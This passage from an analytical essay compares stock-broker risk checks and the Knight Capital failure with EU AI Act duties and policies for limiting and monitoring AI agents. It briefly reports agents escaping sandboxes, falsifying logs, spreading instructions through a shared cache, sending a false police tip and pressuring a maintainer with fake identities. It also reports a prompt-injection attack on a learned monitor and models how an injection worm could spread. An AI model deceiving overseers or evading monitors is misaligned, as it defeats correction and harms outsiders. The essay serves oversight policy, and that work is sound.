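- It sends a correct order for 100 shares, then sends it again 50 times within a second. A check for duplicates refuses the repeats.

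The rule also requires limits on the size of orders and a capital limit for the broker as a whole, though brokers set the numbers themselves. *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2011), in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires brokers to keep the checks under their direct and exclusive control, except for some regulatory checks that they may assign by contract to a customer that is also a broker. A customer therefore can't raise its own credit limit, just as an agent shouldn't be able to edit its own allowlist.

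Trading suits this kind of check unusually well. A program can do little besides place, change or cancel orders. Each order states the stock, the quantity and usually a price, and it means the same thing whoever sends it. Unlike Claude's false police tip, an order for a million shares instead of a thousand is harmful because of a number the broker can read. A fixed rule can enforce a credit limit exactly, as it can the payments assistant's daily cap.

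Some trading abuses depend on the trader's intent. A trader may place an order only to mislead others and cancel it a moment later, but the order looks honest when it is placed. The *Market Access Rule* guidance from FINRA, which oversees US brokers, describes supervisory reviews for potentially manipulative patterns alongside the financial checks.

The rule applies in the same way whether a person, an ordinary program or an AI agent chose the trade. An agent trading through a broker could still buy bad stocks at fair prices, but it couldn't spend more than its limit unless the checks failed.

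### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The checks failed at Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for roughly 10% of trading in US-listed shares. The details come from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's router, SMARS, received large "parent" orders and split them into smaller "child" orders, which it sent to the market. It still contained the code for Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg once had a counter that stopped it when a parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

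In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers. A technician missed the eighth, and nobody checked the installation. The new code reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg. When the market opened on August 1, the seven updated servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which sent child orders continuously because it no longer received the count that would have stopped it.

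The router made about 4 million trades in 45 minutes from 212 customer orders. Knight was left with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold short (sold without owning them). It lost more than $460 million. The trades also moved prices for everyone else. In 37 stocks, the price moved by over 10% while Knight accounted for more than half the trading.

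Knight did have controls:

| Control | What it did | Why it didn't stop the orders |
|---|---|---|
| Checks in the customer interface, order management system and internal trading system | Looked for erroneous orders before they reached the router | The router created the faulty orders afterwards |
| Price cap | Kept buy orders from going more than 9.5% above the market, and sell orders more than 9.5% below | It didn't apply to orders received before the market opened, which included all 212 |
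| $2 million limit on an account that held unmatched trades | Set a maximum position | Passing the limit didn't stop new orders |
| PMON, a risk-monitoring tool | Displayed positions after the trades | It sent no alerts, didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy |

The first row shows a failure of coverage. Knight checked orders before they entered its router, but the router could generate new ones. The SEC faulted Knight for having no adequate check at the last point before orders left for the market. Coding agents have the same gap when a monitor checks the file-editing tool but the agent writes files through the command line.

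A very simple check there would have been enough. For a parent order of 1,000 shares, it would add up the shares in child orders already filled or still open, and refuse any new child order that took the total above 1,000. It would need no information about what Power Peg was or whether it was running.

A firm-wide capital limit would also have worked, though less precisely. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so a $100 million limit that automatically stopped new orders would have taken effect after about 40 seconds. At the same rate of loss, Knight would have lost around $7 million. These figures are rough because trading wasn't that steady, but they show how much difference it makes for a limit to stop orders automatically.

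### Ninety-seven emails

Knight had a warning well before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read such messages when they arrived. OpenAI staff, by contrast, investigated a security alert about their agents but advised that the run could continue.

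Senior staff noticed the growing positions when the market opened, but they couldn't quickly tell where the positions came from because the account held trades from several sources. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technicians tried to repair the router while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven working servers, which caused those servers to run Power Peg as well.

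Knight paid a $12 million penalty, about 2.6% of what it had already lost, and agreed to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The SEC (2013) said this was the first time it had enforced the rule.

### What the rule achieves and what it costs

The losses the rule has prevented are hard to measure, because an order that a broker refuses does no damage. Knight's case is better evidence of the weakness of making a company assess its own coverage than of how well the checks work, since the SEC found that Knight hadn't put the required ones in place.

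Knight believed it complied with the rule. Before the rule took effect, its staff mostly listed their existing controls and confirmed that each one worked. They didn't consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The rule also requires an annual certification by the chief executive, but Knight's chief executive certified only that the firm had "processes" to comply. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting mistake the chief executive hadn't noticed.

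In an earlier, smaller accident in October 2011, a Knight trading desk mistakenly used test data to generate live price quotes, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without reviewing whether others could send erroneous orders. It is better to test the checks directly, which is fairly easy when the limits are numbers. An examiner can send an oversized order to a test copy of the system and confirm that the gate blocks it. FINRA describes firms that test their controls periodically and base the annual certification on the results.

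The checks take work to write and test, delay each order slightly, and block legitimate orders that exceed a limit. A fund that wants to make an unusually large purchase may have to wait for its broker to raise the limit while the price moves. These drawbacks are probably much smaller than the loss in Kairos when fixed rules alone decided. Brokers already described their risks in numbers, so the rule prevented little that they needed to do.

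### The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems

The AI Act applies to many more kinds of work. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, or because its intended use is listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes hiring and credit scoring. The duties fall on providers, who develop a system and put it on the market, and on deployers, who use it in their work.

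Suppose a company uses an agent that reads job applications, ranks the applicants and emails those it rejects. Four articles matter most here.

Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, the agent must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must cover events relevant to identifying risks, to the provider's monitoring after sale and to the deployer's monitoring. The article lists minimum contents for the log only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, so the provider of a hiring agent has to work out which events are relevant.

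Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for at least six months (activeMind.legal, *Article 19*). The deployer has the same duty for the logs it controls.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design the system for human oversight. People must be able to monitor the system, understand its limits, override its output and halt it with a stop button or something similar. The design must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. These measures must be proportionate to the system's risks and autonomy.

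The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of the company deploying the agent. The company must assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. If it has reason to think the agent presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use of the agent and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. Knight had no comparable procedure for its router.

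### Three hundred rejections overnight

The hiring agent could misread a requirement at two in the morning and reject 300 qualified applicants. The log would record every email, and at nine a trained recruiter would read the log, press the stop button and report the problem. The company may well have complied with all four articles, but the applicants would already have received their rejections, and some might have accepted other jobs.

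A gate could have stopped the agent after 20 rejections until a person approved the next batch, which would have held 280 of the emails. This rule needs only a counter, and it would work even if nobody had noticed the error. It couldn't check whether any particular rejection was fair, so the first 20 would still have gone out.

A regulator could read Article 14 more strictly and argue that effective oversight of an autonomous agent means holding its irreversible actions for review. Under the article, people must be able to override or reverse the system's output, and nobody can reverse an email that an applicant has read. The Act's separate requirements on risk management and cybersecurity might support the same conclusion.

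Even so, the provider could meet such a requirement with a human reviewer or a learned monitor instead of a simple one. The Act comes closest to fixed limits in a recital, an introductory passage that explains a law's purpose. The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu refers to "in-built operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself", which is close to Anderson's requirement that a monitor be tamper-proof. But the phrase applies only "where appropriate", and a recital helps to interpret the law without creating a duty of its own.

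Human oversight is also harder to test than a numerical limit. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that regulators can check documentation, cybersecurity and accuracy against defined standards, but that effective oversight is harder to check this way. An inspector can more easily confirm that a stop button works than that a tired recruiter would press it. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands suggests one test inspectors could use, which is to insert known errors and count how many the overseers catch.

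### How complete a log has to be

The Act doesn't require a record of every effect, as complete mediation would. An event stream as sparse as Cowork's default might be enough for one purpose but not for another. Article 12 also doesn't require something outside the agent's reach to produce the log. A log that the agent can falsify, as some of OpenAI's agents learned to do, could therefore satisfy the wording.

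*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) makes a different criticism. It argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough for high-risk work that people and AI do together, because many serious failures come from confusion about who was responsible for what. In the hiring example, such a log would contain the 300 emails but might not show that the recruiter thought a colleague was checking them. Adding those details would help investigators but would also mean recording more of what employees do.

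Six months may also be too short a time to keep logs. Anthropic did not disclose its January break-in until September. The Act's logging duties don't cover tests like that one, but a company that deleted its logs after six months would probably have lost the evidence before anyone looked. Articles 19 and 26 require a longer period if the system's purpose warrants it.

### Which agents count as high-risk

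The Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model are broad enough to cover them, and that the high-risk duties apply only to agents that qualify as high-risk. An agent sold solely for fixing bugs would usually fall outside those duties, however much damage it could do from the command line. The hiring agent would normally fall within them, although it takes far fewer kinds of action. Because the Act classifies systems by what people use them for, an agent's classification is a poor guide to how hard it is to monitor, which depends mainly on what the agent can do.

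General-purpose agents are the difficult case. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, would treat a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding a use in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising promoted it. An office agent marketed for almost any task could therefore be classified as high-risk because somebody might use it to screen job applicants.

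Splitting the work among several agents wouldn't avoid this. WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) explains that agents that supply data to a decision-making system would count together with it as one system. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Providers thus have a reason to narrow what they offer, which is part of what the monitoring proposal recommends. But a provider that clearly and consistently excludes hiring from its agent's stated purpose may avoid the high-risk duties without installing any control that prevents customers from using the agent for hiring.

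### Duties that start in December 2027

None of these duties applies yet. The high-risk rules for uses listed in Annex III were due to start on August 2, 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, moved that date to December 2, 2027, and set August 2, 2028 for systems that are high-risk because of the product they belong to. Its stated reasons include delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. It did not change the wording of Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26, but it allows the Commission to limit some duties where product law already provides equivalent protection.

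According to a Council of the European Union working paper written while the change was under discussion, no AI system legally counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply. Even related duties with earlier start dates therefore apply to nobody until then.

Systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Agents may not stay exempt for long, since developers often replace the underlying model, which could well count as a significant change. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even without such a change.

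Other parts of the Act apply to agents sooner. Transparency rules for systems that interact with people began to apply in August 2026. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, must manage risks that include autonomous behaviour and use in agents. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in April that the Act covers agents "mainly" as general-purpose AI systems (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI agents covered by EU rules 'mainly' as general-purpose AI systems*). The Commission describes its thinking on agents as "only preliminary". In explaining how the Act applies to them, it does not call for fixed limits on their actions or a complete log of their effects.

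Both laws require companies to document their safeguards mainly for regulators. A US broker must keep a written description of its controls for SEC examiners, and Knight's description still omitted important systems nearly a year after the deadline. A provider of high-risk AI will have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities. A company choosing a coding agent today depends largely on what the developer publishes about its sandbox and monitoring.

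## Should deployment be limited to what simple monitors cover?

Outside a few areas such as stock trading, the law mostly leaves companies to decide whether an agent should do work that fixed rules can't judge. Suppose a company wants an agent to pay invoices from new suppliers. A simple monitor can cap the payments, but it can't tell whether an invoice is genuine. The company has three main options:

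- Strict limit: the agent pays only suppliers on an approved list, which a fixed rule can check, and people handle the rest.
- Mixed approach: fixed rules cap what the agent can spend and where it can connect, and a person or a learned monitor decides whether to pay each new supplier.
- Broad deployment: the agent pays whichever invoices it thinks are genuine, and the company relies mainly on the model's training and a learned monitor to prevent mistakes.

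### The case for a strict limit

With a strict limit, the company can work out the worst outcome without predicting what the agent will do. If the agent can pay only 30 known suppliers, and at most $10,000 a day in total, the company can lose no more than that each day, and it can ask the suppliers for refunds. *The Sandboxing Manifesto* describes a sandbox as replacing trust in the agent with trust in a specification, which people can at least read and test.

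*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) supports part of this position. It ranks AI systems by how much control people hand over to them, with systems that write and run new code on their own at the top. Mitchell and colleagues argue that risks to people grow with each level and that nobody should build the top one. But the safeguard they want is continuing human control, which isn't the same as a simple monitor. Having a person approve every payment to a new supplier would meet much of their concern, even though no fixed rule could judge those payments. And strictly limiting deployment to what simple monitors cover would still let an agent write and run any code in a sealed sandbox, which comes close to what they oppose.

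*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guarantee closer to that of a simple monitor. Its framework combines a mathematical model of how an AI system affects the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification if the model is right. For a payment cap, the model is trivial, since a $500 payment always adds $500 to the total. For the false police tip, the model would have to represent whether anyone saw the crime and what detectives do with tips. The paper supports requiring a guarantee before deployment, but not keeping the monitor simple, because a sophisticated verifier could in theory approve work that no short list of rules can cover.

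### The case for a mixed approach

Anthropic puts limits on an agent's environment ahead of training and learned monitors, and argues that a tight boundary also lets an operator supervise less. It offers developers a ready-made container in which Claude Code can run unattended, with no one approving each action. Where no such boundary is available, safety depends more on the model and its monitors.

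The security researcher Johann Rehberger reached a similar conclusion by attacking auto mode, Claude Code's learned monitor. According to Willison, Rehberger reported in August 2026 that one attack worked about 80% of the time. In a few runs, Claude detected the malicious program and tried to stop it, but the monitor blocked Claude's command. Rehberger recommends running unattended agents in a sandbox with restricted network access and no credentials, and monitoring them as well.

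In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) come close to this position for policy reasons. They think extra investment in controlling what agents can do would probably achieve more than extra investment in alignment (getting models to pursue what people intend).

One objection to the mixed approach is that it leaves the hardest cases to a judge that makes mistakes. Defenders of the approach can reply that the boundary limits the harm from each mistake, and that fixed rules alone would rule out too much. Kairos, for example, completed half as many tasks without its judge. But a boundary that lets an agent email anyone and pay anyone up to $1 million does little to limit harm. "Mixed" therefore covers a wide range of policies, some nearly as loose as broad deployment.

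### The case for broad deployment

Few people defend broad deployment as a general principle, but some products' default settings come close to it. Claude Code's learned monitor is on by default and its sandbox is off, even though Anthropic advises putting the sandbox boundary first.

The best argument for broad deployment is that trained models can interpret meaning. A learned monitor can compare an invoice with the contract and detect that the supplier never did the work, which a fixed rule can't do. An agent also keeps its training in environments where nobody has built a boundary. Anthropic reports that single prompt injections succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan.

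The same benchmark also shows the weakness of relying on training. When attackers could adapt their approach over 100 attempts, they succeeded 5–6% of the time. An attacker can easily make 100 attempts through a public email address.

People who treat alignment as the main problem don't necessarily favour broad deployment, because they can believe that training matters most and still think current training isn't good enough. Kapoor and Narayanan report that the AI safety community largely viewed the 2026 incidents as a crisis for alignment, and that calls to slow AI development have grown alongside such warnings.

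### The cost of not deploying

Anthropic argues that as agents become able to do work that once required a person or a team, more is lost by not deploying them, until the tradeoff heavily favours adoption, as long as developers can make the products safe. This argument counts against any limit that excludes a lot of useful work.

Whether a strict limit is worthwhile depends on how the losses it prevents compare with the value of the tasks it rules out. Suppose an agent could do 10,000 tasks a month, each worth $20, and one task in 10,000 causes a serious loss. Suppose also that the limit halves the number of tasks and, on an assumption that favors it, prevents every serious loss. The limited agent is then worth $100,000 a month. Without the limit, the agent is worth $200,000 a month minus, on average, one serious loss. Removing the limit therefore pays only if the average serious loss is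 below $100,000.

If agents improve and each task becomes worth $40, that threshold doubles to $200,000, which is Anthropic's point. But Anthropic also says the potential damage grows as agents gain abilities and access. If the average loss rises from $50,000 to $500,000 over the same period, the limit becomes more worthwhile even though each task is worth more. The error rate matters just as much, and Anthropic thinks better training and safeguards have steadily reduced it. Nobody has good estimates of task value, average loss and error rate together for real deployments, so the argument doesn't settle the question in general.

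The calculation also shows that a strict limit gives up less than not deploying at all, because half the tasks still get done. Deciding whether to impose the limit means comparing the value of the other half with the losses that would come with them.

Anthropic sells agents, so it has a commercial interest in its conclusion, but it has sometimes decided against general release. In April 2026, it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it judged the potential damage too high, though it expected to release similarly capable models more widely as defenders strengthened critical systems.

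### Will boundaries hold against more capable agents?

Both the strict limit and the mixed approach need a boundary the agent can't break. Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, considered this question in September 2026, mostly by evaluating other people's arguments.

One side blames the incidents on poor security. Willison quotes the security researcher Thomas Ptacek, who thinks a freely downloadable model from 2025, with suitable tools, could have escaped a similar sandbox and attacked most networks. On this view, OpenAI's incident surprised only people who assumed its sandboxes were better. Joshua Saxe likewise says in ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse Now* that basic, well-known practices would have stopped the incidents, but he limits this claim to the abilities of current AI, or perhaps those of three months earlier.

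That qualification matters because agents are getting better at hacking. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes a tester who judged an off-the-shelf virtual machine inadequate because an OpenAI model built for security work succeeded so often in a test. The tester explained that a virtual machine has too many features an attacker can exploit, and that even a display adds some.

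This is a good reason to remove features, but less of a reason to give up on boundaries. OpenAI's plain block on outgoing connections held against an agent that had already taken over its virtual machine, whereas the complicated package server failed. In the forum post *deepy's Shortform*, deepy also argues that breaking out of two layers of isolation is much harder than finding a bug in a proxy. But each feature an operator removes may be one the agent needs. As agents become better hackers, a trustworthy simple monitor may be able to cover less work, even if the rules stay the same.

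Kapoor and Narayanan take a middle view. They believe known methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but that controlling agents is still an unsolved problem and will need continued investment as agents become more capable. This view fits the evidence better than either extreme. The failures so far involved avoidable mistakes, but they provide little evidence of how a well-built boundary would hold up against the agents of 2028.

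deepy raises a different worry, which is that better security could make the long-term danger worse. If OpenAI pauses only until its sandboxes improve, it may go back to building more capable models without having solved alignment. This is a fair objection to treating containment as sufficient. It is a poor reason to keep weak sandboxes, since outsiders would pay for the warnings that those sandboxes let through.

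### Instructions that spread from agent to agent

Green also describes a problem that a perfect boundary around each agent wouldn't solve. OpenAI's agents worked in separate sandboxes, but the instructions they left in the shared package cache changed what other agents did. Willison quotes Green's warning that email, Slack and shared documents could carry instructions between people's personal agents in the same way. The result would be a worm, which is a program or text that makes each victim pass it on to others. OpenAI's researchers have shown that models will pass on prompt injections of this kind, although as of September Green knew of none in the wild.

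A worm like this could spread through email without breaking any rule about destinations, because every message would go from a permitted sender to a permitted recipient. It would grow if each hijacked agent hijacked more than one other on average. At a success rate of 0.1% per message, each agent would need to message more than 1,000 others. With a cap of 50 messages a day, that would take at least 20 days, which might be long enough for somebody to notice and reset the agent.

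The 0.1% average may not apply. Many agents run the same model, so a text that an attacker has refined until it works on one could work on most of them. If half of all messages succeeded, a hijacked agent would need to send only three to keep the worm growing, and no practical cap could prevent that. A rule that tracks provenance could still help, but it would also hold back many ordinary replies.

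### What the rules have to define

Critics of fixed rules point out that harm often depends on meaning, as it did with the police tip. The best reply is that an operator can set a strict limit without defining harm, by permitting only a set of actions whose worst result it can accept. The company in the example doesn't have to detect fake invoices if its agent can pay only approved suppliers.

The operator has to consider what permitted actions can do in combination. If 1,000 agents can each spend $10,000 a day, a single attack that works on all of them could cost $10 million. *17,600 Actions*, an article by the container software company Docker, warns that an agent can stray from its task through thousands of actions that each look plausible. A counter shared by all the agents would limit their total spending, but it couldn't recognise every harmful combination of actions.

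Better data can extend what simple rules cover. CoSAI, the Coalition for Secure AI, distinguishes between what an agent can reach and what it may do there. It describes a gym agent whose permissions specified which part of a service it could call but not whose reservation it could act on. If the booking system records who owns each reservation, a fixed rule can require the owner to match the person making the request. No comparable record shows whether a police tip is true, so a strict limit would rule out tips altogether.

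How much this matters depends on how much valuable work requires that kind of judgement. Very little of the work on stock orders seems to require it, but a lot of an office assistant's work probably does.

### Pressure to loosen the limits

A deployment limit protects people only while the operator keeps it in place. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that a year earlier it would have refused outright to give Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services. By May 2026, that level of access was routine and had made Anthropic's developers more productive. Anthropic also moved parts of Cowork out of the virtual machine after the original design proved unreliable.

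These changes suggest that a company will reconsider a limit when it gets in the way of useful work. They may have been justified, since Anthropic had learned more about its models and its safeguards had improved. Limits can also be very easy to change. A sandbox tool that Willison helped develop lets a user change the list of permitted sites while the agent is running.

Leading AI companies haven't been especially cautious either. Kapoor and Narayanan admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. Alderson, in *AI safety vs security*, had expected the real risk to come from ordinary users' badly configured sandboxes, and was surprised by escapes at the leading developers. If those companies struggle, a firm with a small IT department probably won't do better.

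The mixed approach has an advantage because operators are more likely to keep it on. A limit that halves an agent's output gives them a strong reason to remove it. As an invented example, suppose a strict limit prevents 95% of serious losses where it is used, but only 40% of companies keep it on. A looser limit prevents 80%, and 90% of companies keep it on. If the companies are otherwise alike, the strict limit prevents 38% of serious losses overall and the looser one prevents 72%.

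Supporters of a strict limit can answer that governments should make it compulsory, as the SEC did for stockbrokers. Complying would then not put a company at a disadvantage to its competitors. However, brokers gave up little useful work to comply with the SEC's rule. Companies that expected to lose half of an agent's work would lobby hard against a similar rule, or describe their agents in ways that avoided it.

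### Harm to people who never chose the agent

The people an agent harms often had no say in its deployment. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the UK AI Security Institute on the most serious case in its hacking exercise. An agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer, who had no part in the test, stopped the attack by spotting the code and refusing it.

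Suppose the company pays only a fifth of each serious loss and outsiders bear the rest. The company then gains from removing the limit whenever the average loss is below $500,000, but society as a whole is worse off once the average loss exceeds $100,000. Between those figures, a company acting in its own interest would remove the limit even though society would be better off keeping it.

Kapoor and Narayanan would make AI companies liable for what their agents do, which would bring the two thresholds closer together. Liability would also let each company choose its own safeguards, so a company with an excellent learned monitor could avoid a strict limit. But liability works only if somebody can trace the harm to its source. The Philadelphia police didn't know that an AI model had sent the tip until Anthropic told them. Compensation also can't undo every harm, and a small company may be unable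 to pay for serious damage.

Outsiders may not even find out how to complain. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined 63 public documents about agents, including research papers and product documentation:

| Feature | Documents that described it clearly |
|---|---|
| How the agent's tools connect it to other systems | 40 |
| Records of what the agent did | 37 |
| Where checks interrupt the agent | 6 |
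| Recovery after a wrong action | 2 |
| A way to challenge an action | 1 |

Developers in this sample seem to explain how they record an agent's actions much more often than how anyone could stop or correct those actions. The sample isn't representative, though, and a product may have safeguards that its documentation doesn't mention.

### Limits by type of effect

A company can apply different policies to different agent actions. The simplest compromise is to let agents read more freely than they write. Anthropic notes that an agent with read-only access to a database can be deployed far more broadly than one that changes live data.

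Read-only access keeps an agent from damaging data but not from leaking it. An agent that reads sensitive records would also need to be blocked from sending messages outside the company, so people would have to send them.

### Limits by reversibility

Another option is to check only the actions that are hard to undo. Shi and DiFranzo recommend checks before such actions, and also where uncertainty is high or the action affects people other than the user. Docker similarly wants explicit authorisation for external and destructive actions, because asking a person to approve everything removes much of the benefit of using an agent.

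The invoice agent could prepare any number of payments, and pay known suppliers up to the cap. Payments to new suppliers would wait a day, during which a person could cancel them. This makes an otherwise irreversible action reversible for a while, and the monitor only has to track the time. The delay helps only if someone reviews the queue, and it would be useless for an agent that has to respond within minutes.

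Reversibility can also be hard to recognise. A developer can restore an earlier version of a file, but this doesn't undo the change if another system has already copied the new version to thousands of customers. The monitor would have to classify actions by what happens next as well as by the command the agent uses. Where the next step is known, an operator can use fixed rules, such as treating every change to an automatically published folder as irreversible.

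### Wider access earned by evidence

Agents could also start under a strict limit and get wider access as evidence accumulates. This is attractive because it lets people who disagree about current agents agree on what would change their minds.

The company would need a lot of evidence, though. If an agent completes n independent tasks without a serious failure, then by a standard rule of thumb its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing a rate below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 tasks in a row without a serious failure. A busy customer-service agent might complete that many in weeks, but an agent that prepares annual accounts never would. The company would also have to check the results carefully enough to catch any serious failure.

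The evidence also has to come from conditions similar to those the agent will face. A record of paying 30,000 invoices from known suppliers is weak evidence of how well an agent detects fake ones from strangers. Attackers may ignore an agent while it can spend only $100 and target it once it can spend $100,000. A new model can behave differently from the one whose record justified the access. Anthropic also points out that a remotely hosted tool can change at any time after an operator approves it.

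Small steps make these problems easier to manage. A company could double the spending cap after each successful period, keep the other rules in place, and return to the lower cap when it changes the model. If the evidence was misleading, the cap would still limit the loss. Adding a new kind of action, such as paying strangers, is a bigger step, and the company would first need to test it separately with fake invoices and no real money.
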